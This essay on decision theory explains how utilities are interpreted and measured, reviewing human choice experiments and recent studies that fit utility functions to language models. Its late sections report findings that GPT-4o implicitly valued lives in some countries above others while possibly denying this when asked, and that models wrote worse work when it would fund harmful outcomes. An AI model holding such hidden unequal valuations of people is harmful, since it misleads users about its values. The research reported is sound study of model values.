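These disputes partly reflect two ideas of what a utility is. It may be a state of the agent, such as the strength of a desire, that helps cause its choices. Or it may only summarise the choices, as an average summarises a list of numbers. Samir Okasha, in "On the Interpretation of Decision Theory" (2016), notes that philosophers usually hold the first view and economists the second. He argues that the first is better for describing and explaining behaviour, but that we need the second when we use decision theory to say how agents ought to choose.

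Suppose, for example, that an agent desires coffee, tea, water and nothing with strengths of 1, 0.64, 0.09 and 0. It compares lotteries by averaging the square roots of these strengths, weighted by probability. It meets all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, and the observer finds utilities of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0. These summarise its choices perfectly, but they are not its strengths of desire. So even if rationality requires an agent to satisfy the conditions, it doesn't follow that the agent should average its strengths of desire. Someone who takes utilities to be mental states needs another argument for that.

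Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) argue in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory" that representation theorems can't explain what utilities are. Real people violate the theorems' conditions, so if a person's utilities were by definition the numbers that a theorem provides, most people would have none, although they plainly want some things more than others. Also, if "tea has more utility for her than water" only means that she chooses tea over water, it can't explain why she does. A defender of the summary view can answer that a summary can still predict new choices. Prediction may be all we want for a firm or an insect.

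Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) gives another reason to look for the attitudes behind a utility function. A person may turn down a gamble because additional money is worth less and less to her, or because she gives extra weight to how badly things could go. Expected utility theory represents both attitudes by the shape of one utility curve. Buchak instead represents attitudes to risk with a separate function, much like $g$ in rank-dependent utility. On her account, then, some of what the utility function leaves out does appear in behaviour if the observer asks about enough gambles, as it did for the agent that squares probabilities.

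Behaviour can't always settle whether a utility function only redescribes the policy. In *Rational Decisions*, their lecture slides for a Berkeley course, Russell and Song point out that a rational agent need not represent or calculate with utilities. Their example is a lookup table that plays perfect noughts and crosses. The game has only 5,478 possible positions, so the table can store a good move for each position in which it is the machine's turn. Suppose a second machine assigns 1 to a win, 0 to a draw and −1 to a loss, searches all possible continuations, and picks a move that guarantees the best result. If the table stores exactly the moves that the second machine would make, the two have the same policy.

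Both machines have the same utility function if utility is a summary of behaviour, but only the second has one if utility is a cause of behaviour, because nothing in the table stands for winning. The shortest-program test agrees with the summary view here. It counts the table as goal-directed, although the table never looks ahead, because a search program with three numbers is probably a shorter way to predict the table's moves than a list of them. Shah's position suggests why the difference matters. He expects that an agent that maximises an explicitly represented utility function will usually have goals in the ordinary sense, since such a function has to be fairly simple.

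Utilities may still explain the table indirectly. Somebody had to work out its entries, most likely with a search like the second machine's, and the values of winning and losing guided that search. Those values caused the table to contain the moves it does, but they play no part in looking up a move.

If the rules change so that three in a row loses, an engineer can adapt the second machine by swapping the values of a win and a loss, whereas the table needs new entries throughout. A bigger table could cover the new rules too, so a defender of the summary view can say that the machines differ only in their policy over a wider range of situations. But somebody would have to have built the bigger table in advance. An observer who wants to know how a machine will cope with rules its makers never considered has to find out which kind it is, and can't learn that from games under the old rules.

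## What happens when people and language models are asked

An observer can test whether an agent has a utility function by estimating one from some of its choices and checking whether it predicts others. Experimenters have done this with people since the 1940s and, more recently, with language models. People's measured utilities depend on how the observer asks for them. Language models give surprisingly orderly answers, but it is less clear what those answers predict.

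### An early measurement

*An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Mosteller and Nogee, 1951) reports one of the first laboratory measurements of utility. Mosteller and Nogee offered bets on a dice game to about fifteen people, some Harvard students and the others National Guardsmen. A participant could refuse a bet or stake 5 cents on winning a larger sum. Each bet came up many times, and people often accepted it on one occasion and refused it on another. Mosteller and Nogee assumed that a participant was indifferent between accepting and refusing at the prize where that participant accepted half the time.

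If refusing has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1, indifference to a bet that wins a sum $x$ with probability $p$ means that

$$p\,u(x) - (1-p) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad u(x) = \frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For example, someone who accepts a bet half the time when it gives them a one-in-three chance of winning 12 cents has a utility of 2 for 12 cents. Mosteller and Nogee drew a curve for each participant from such answers and used it to predict choices between more complicated bets. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes ran a second experiment with the psychologist Sidney Siegel in 1954. According to Moscati (2016), both teams concluded that their results supported expected utility theory and showed that utility is measurable.

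The rule about accepting half the time goes beyond the theorem, which assumes the agent has one fixed ranking of its options. These participants gave different answers to the same question, so the experimenters had to decide which answers reflected a preference and which were noise.

### Choices near certainty

In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known choices that violate independence. In a 1979 paper, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported giving 95 people a simpler version. 80 per cent of them chose 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain over an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. But 65 per cent chose a 20 per cent chance of 4,000 over a 25 per cent chance of 3,000.

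These choices have the same structure as Yudkowsky's example with \$1 million and \$5 million. The second pair is the same as the first except that every chance of winning is divided by four, so independence is the condition in doubt.

Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, looked for the point at which expected utility breaks down. Their method compares one lottery with another. Suppose a participant has a lottery that pays \$30 with probability $p$ and otherwise \$10. The experimenter looks for the probability $q$ at which a lottery between \$30 and nothing is equally good. If we give \$30 a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0, expected utility implies that

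$$q = u(\$10) + p\,\big(1 - u(\$10)\big).$$

A graph of $q$ against $p$ should therefore be a straight line. Andreoni and Sprenger found that expected utility fits people's choices well when neither option is close to certain, but fails near certainty for about 40 per cent of people. This matters for von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction because every question it asks about odds compares a certain outcome with a lottery.

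### Matching a probability or a sum of money

An observer can measure the utility of money by fixing a sum and asking which chance of a larger prize is equally good, as in the construction, or by fixing the gamble and asking which certain sum is equally good. Suppose someone says that \$40 for certain is as good as a 50 per cent chance of \$100. If later asked which chance of \$100 is as good as \$40, they should say 50 per cent. If they say 60 per cent, \$40 has a utility of 0.6 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

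In *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, Hershey and Schoemaker (1985) ran this check in four experiments, covering gains and losses and both question orders. Each participant's second question used their answer to the first. The two methods gave seriously different results in all four. Asking for a probability gives systematically higher utilities than asking for a certainty equivalent, according to a later summary in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005).

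A failure of independence alone doesn't explain the result, because rank-dependent utility, which drops independence, also predicts that the two answers match. In the example, \$40 is as good as a 50 per cent chance of \$100 and also as good as a 60 per cent chance of it. By transitivity, the two chances would have to be equally good, yet everybody prefers the higher one. So either indifference isn't transitive or the person has no single ranking that both questions measure.

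Hershey and Schoemaker favour the second explanation. When a person has to name a probability, the certain sum stays the same, so they treat it as something they already have. They then see the gamble as a chance to gain more or lose what they have, and people dislike such gambles. Random error can also bias the utilities, but not in the pattern that Hershey and Schoemaker observed.

Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, tested this idea with 136 students, paying each according to one randomly chosen decision. About half compared a fixed sum with a list of gambles whose odds changed from row to row, and the rest compared a fixed gamble with a list of changing sums. The instructions called the options A and B and never mentioned owning or trading anything. Students in the first group were three to four times as likely to show risk aversion as those in the second, who generally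 valued gambles at close to their average payout.

A theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin predicts this difference. In their theory, people add to the value of each result any gain over what they expected, and subtract any loss, which counts for more. Suppose losses count double and someone expects \$10 for certain. Winning \$30 is then worth $30 + 20 = 50$, winning nothing is worth $0 - 2 \times 10 = -20$, and getting the \$10 is worth 10. The matching probability of winning \$30 satisfies

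$$50q - 20(1-q) = 10,$$

so $q$ is 3/7, or about 0.43. If the same person expects a gamble with a one-in-three chance of \$30, the theory implies that exactly \$10 is as good as the gamble. On a scale from nothing to \$30, the utility of \$10 is therefore 0.43 when the observer fixes the money and 0.33 when the observer fixes the gamble.

### Comparing gambles with gambles

An observer who asks for matching sums can use an even chance of the best prize in every question, or a 75 per cent chance. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, point out that this choice changes the measured utility function, though by the uniqueness theorem it should not. They blame the special appeal of certainty, which again puts independence in doubt. They also warn against using one answer to build the next question, because an early error then affects everything that follows.

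Their remedy is to compare gambles only with other gambles. To measure tea, the observer could offer an even chance of tea or nothing and find the probability $r$ at which the agent considers $R(r)$, the gamble between coffee and nothing, equally good. Expected utility gives $0.5\,u(\text{tea}) = r$, so the utility of tea is $r/0.5$. This avoids the effect of certainty but not every violation of independence. The agent that squares probabilities is indifferent at $r = 0.4$, because $0.5^2 \times 0.64 = 0.4^2$. The observer therefore records 0.8 for tea, as in the original procedure, and mispredicts the same choices.

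Bleichrodt and colleagues tested five methods on the same 65 economics students in Murcia. They paid the students to attend five sessions, one for each method, at least a week apart. The students made hypothetical choices about living for a given number of years in poor health. In the table, death has a utility of 0 and every failed gamble ends in death. State A involves moderate pain, some anxiety and some trouble walking and washing. The last column shows the utility of life in state A relative to full health, calculated from the median answer by assuming that twice as many years are worth twice as much.

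| Question | Median answer | Utility of state A |
|---|---|---|
| Which chance of 24 healthy years matches 24 certain years in state A? | 68 per cent | 0.68 |
| How many certain years in state A match that chance of 24 healthy years? | 27 years | 0.60 |
| That chance of how many healthy years matches 24 certain years in state A? | 28 years | 0.79 |
| Which chance of 24 healthy years matches a 35 per cent chance of 24 years in state A? | 17 per cent | 0.49 |
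| A 35 per cent chance of how many healthy years matches a 35 per cent chance of 24 years in state A? | 11 years | 0.46 |

The answers to the second and third questions should both have been 24 years. The 17 per cent in the fourth row should have been about 24 per cent, which is 35 per cent of the 68 per cent in the first row. This last comparison doesn't depend on how people value extra years, because both questions are about 24 years. Methods with a guaranteed option gave higher utilities than methods with two gambles. A doctor who used the first method would therefore rate life in state A much higher than a doctor who used the fourth.

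Bleichrodt and colleagues also tried to reconcile the answers with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's theory that people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, weigh losses more heavily than gains, and give small probabilities too much weight. For 24 years in state A, seven of the ten pairs of methods gave significantly different results under expected utility, and four did under prospect theory. Some improvement was likely, since they had fitted prospect theory's extra parameters to these answers. No theory they tried removed all the differences.

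### Do people have cyclic preferences?

In 1969, Tversky published an experiment designed to produce cyclic preferences. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of \$5 to an 11/24 chance of \$4. Each gamble had a slightly higher chance of winning than the one before and a prize 25 cents smaller. He showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win.

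Tversky used a preliminary test to select eight of 18 people, who then chose from each pair 20 times. They tended to take the larger prize when choosing between neighbours in the series, but the better chance when choosing between its two ends, where the difference in chances was obvious. Their majority choices formed a cycle, much like the one with the Christmas ornaments. Because Tversky selected people who seemed likely to behave this way, his experiment shows that some people do, but it doesn't measure how common they are.

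Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober disputed even this in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). They argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't show that the person ever had cyclic preferences. Suppose a person's tastes vary from day to day, and each of these rankings of A, B and C holds on a third of days:

- A over B over C
- B over C over A
- C over A over B

Each ranking is transitive, but over many days the person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time.

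Tastes that vary in this way still have to obey a limit. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so if $P(A,B)$ is the chance of choosing A over B, then

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) \leq 2.$$

The person in the example is at the limit. Someone who always chose in a cycle would reach 3. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found that many of the supposed cycles are compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

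This preserves transitivity, but a person whose ranking changes from day to day doesn't have a single utility function. The observer would need to know how often each ranking holds. A two-thirds choice rate in all three pairs also fits a person with fixed cyclic preferences who picks the option they like less a third of the time, so choice frequencies alone don't always show which explanation is right.

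### Turning frequencies into numbers

Variation in an agent's choices can show how far apart two options are in utility. Random-utility models measure this distance by assuming that each option's utility fluctuates and that the agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. The closer two options are, the more often their order switches.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed the classic version in 1927, in which each utility follows a bell curve. If option $x$ has average utility $\mu_x$ and variance $\sigma_x^2$, the fluctuations are independent, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

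$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right).$$

The model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 replaces $\Phi$ with a logistic curve, which is easier to calculate and has a similar shape:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_x - u_y)}}.$$

Chess ratings use the same idea. A player's rating reflects how often they beat other players, and the difference between two players' ratings implies the chance that one will beat the other.

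These utilities look like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, but their scale comes from the assumed noise. Suppose an agent chooses coffee over tea 75 per cent of the time and tea over water 99 per cent of the time. If water is set at 0 and coffee at 1, the logistic model puts tea at 0.81. Thurstone's model, with the same variance for every drink, puts it at 0.78. The observer hasn't asked about lotteries, so can't tell from either number which gamble between coffee and water the agent would accept in place of tea.

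Inferring utilities from choice frequencies fails for an agent whose choices never vary. If the agent always chooses coffee over tea, the best fit places their utilities infinitely far apart, even if the agent would give up tea for an 81 per cent chance of coffee. Frequencies give the same utilities as lotteries only if the agent's mistakes depend on differences in expected utility exactly as the model assumes. An observer can test that assumption by also asking about lotteries.

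### Repairing a cycle

A random-utility model returns numbers even when the agent's preferences are cyclic. Suppose someone prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. We can find the utilities that best fit these preferences, but the result depends on how we measure fit.

One approach treats each preference as a demand that the better flavour be one unit higher, and minimises the sum of the squared errors. Write $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ for the differences in utility along the three links. They must add up to zero, because the links return to the start. Therefore

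$$(d_1 - 1)^2 + (d_2 - 1)^2 + (d_3 - 1)^2 = d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + 3,$$

which is smallest when all three differences are zero. The least-squares repair makes the three flavours equally good. Mathematicians call this a Hodge decomposition. It splits any set of preference strengths into a part that comes from a utility function and a part that only goes round in cycles. Here the first part is zero.

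Another approach keeps the preferences strict and reverses as few as possible. Reversing any one of the three links removes the cycle, so three orders are equally good repairs:

| Preference reversed | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| Mint over vanilla | Vanilla, chocolate, mint |
| Vanilla over chocolate | Chocolate, mint, vanilla |
| Chocolate over mint | Mint, vanilla, chocolate |

Each flavour comes first in one order and last in another, and nothing in the person's preferences favours one order over the others.

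The methods can disagree even when we know how strong the preferences are. Suppose a person prefers vanilla to chocolate with a strength of 3, chocolate to mint with a strength of 2, and mint to vanilla with a strength of 1. The Hodge method subtracts the average, 2, from each link, which leaves 1, 0 and −1. Vanilla is then one unit above chocolate and mint, which are equal. If we reverse the weakest link instead, chocolate ranks above mint. The Hodge method's least-squares answer is also much easier to compute, because no known method can always find the smallest set of reversals in a reasonable time when there are many options.

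Whoever builds the utility function can therefore choose the repair as well as the usual zero and unit. The choice of repair matters more because different repairs lead to different predicted choices.

### Utility functions for language models

Language models are convenient subjects for these methods because an experimenter can ask thousands of questions and start a new conversation for each, which provides the reset that people lack. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B".

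They usually asked each question ten times and in both orders, with a setting that lets answers vary. The 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so they asked about only some, mostly pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility or had not come up often. They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers and checked whether it predicted answers they had left out. The main text reports 23 language models, but an appendix lists 33. They range from Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to Llama 3.1 with 405 billion, and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2.

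**Transitivity.** Mazeika and colleagues drew sets of three outcomes at random and estimated the chance that a model's answers would form a cycle. It fell below 1 per cent for the largest models. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. But the measure doesn't distinguish cyclic preferences from ties, because a model that is indifferent between three outcomes and answers at random also scores 25 per cent, even though its preferences are transitive. Some of the decline may come from larger models having fewer ties.

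The experimenters included lotteries among the options, such as an even chance of \$100 or nothing. They compared each lottery's fitted utility with its expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes' utilities weighted by probability. The gap was smaller in more capable models, even for uncertain events with no stated odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 came close to the average over individual candidates.

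This result is the more informative one because the scale of the utilities came from noise, and nothing in the fitting forced a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its outcomes. The closer the two are, the better the fitted utilities can stand in for von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The result supports independence as an approximation, but a small average error doesn't rule out systematic failures of the kind Allais found in people.

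The utilities also predicted held-out answers better for larger models, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as the emergence of value systems. They usually measure capability by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. A model that does badly on such a test may also misread the descriptions or have trouble following the instruction to choose a letter. Part of the trend may therefore arise because larger models are better at answering questions, whatever they value.

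Some of the utilities implied preferences that nobody is likely to have intended. For GPT-4o, one life in Japan had the same utility as roughly ten in the United States. The experimenters calculated these exchange rates by fitting a curve $a \ln N + b$ to the utility of saving $N$ lives in each country. The curve flattens quickly, so a small difference in utility can produce a large exchange rate. If $a = 1$ for two countries, a difference of 2.3 in $b$ gives a rate of ten to one. The exchange rate is therefore much more sensitive than the ranking to small errors and to the choice of curve.

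### Option order, wording and forced choice

Models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. When the choice was close, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. They averaged the answers from both orders of the outcomes, so that always answering "A" counted as an even split, and found that the fitted utilities then predicted held-out answers much better.

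They illustrate the point with GPT-4o's answers about money and a car:

| Sum offered against the car | Answer with the money as A | Answer with the money as B |
|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | the car | the car |
| \$3,000 | the money | the car |
| \$10,000 | the money | the money |

The order of the options affects the model's answers only when the options are of similar value. This pattern is as consistent with a gap in the model's preferences as with indifference. Thornley's small-improvement test, which offers slightly more money, would help to distinguish the two. If the model still answers "A" in both orders at \$4,000 or \$5,000, it either has a gap or can't tell such sums apart in value. Averaging the answers over both orders treats all these cases as exact ties.

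Mazeika and colleagues take a model's decisiveness as a sign that its preferences are complete. But a forced choice can't reveal gaps in its preferences, so the completeness results show only how consistently a model picks the same outcome. The same limitation applies to the exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues say that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

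Wording made less difference. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the experimenters translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the request, replaced "A" and "B" with other labels, and placed the questions after long passages of computer code. The utilities remained strongly correlated in every test. However, the correlation can be high even when the utilities of a few outcomes change, and all the versions asked for a choice between two options.

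Training can change the utilities considerably. Mazeika and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to answer like a simulated assembly of US citizens. Its answers matched the assembly's majority on 73.2 per cent of test questions before training and 90.6 per cent afterwards.

### From answers to behaviour

If a model's utilities guide what it does, they should predict more than its answers to questions with two options. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the models were still stating preferences rather than acting on them.

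Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a more demanding test on seven newer models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first repeated the measurement with outcomes about religions, animal species, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out answers on average, and at least 88.9 per cent for every model and subject. The orderly answers seen in the models of 2024 therefore also appear in these newer ones.

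Next, they gave each model a writing task and told it that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Each model did the task twice, once for an outcome it had ranked high and once for one it had ranked low. The tasks were essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Three other language models compared the two pieces without knowing which outcome each was written for. Zhou and Ackerman ran the same comparison with other changes to the instructions.

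| Change to the instructions | How often the judges preferred the changed version | Clear effect in the expected direction, out of 28 combinations of model and task |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked instead of low-ranked outcome | 51.2 per cent | 0 |
| Explicit request for special effort | 76.8 per cent | 25 |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2 per cent | 10 |

With 8,400 pairs of texts in the first row, even a fairly small effect should have shown up. The models could evidently write better, since they did so when asked. What the sponsor would fund also had some effect on their writing. When winning would fund something generally harmful, the judges preferred the result to work done with no sponsor only 40.5 per cent of the time.

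Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that a preference motivates a model elsewhere. However, many of the low-ranked outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a country that the model ranked low. An agent that maximises expected utility and can improve its work without giving anything up should do its best for any outcome it prefers to nothing, so we would expect its work to be equally good in the two versions. But such an agent would not have needed a request for special effort, so the models' effort seems to depend much more on their instructions than on the utilities. The models may also not have believed that the sponsor was real.

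Other behaviour follows the measured preferences more closely. Slama and colleagues (2026), cited by Zhou and Ackerman, found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Giving advice and refusing a request are choices between options, so they resemble the questions that produced the utilities more than essay quality does.
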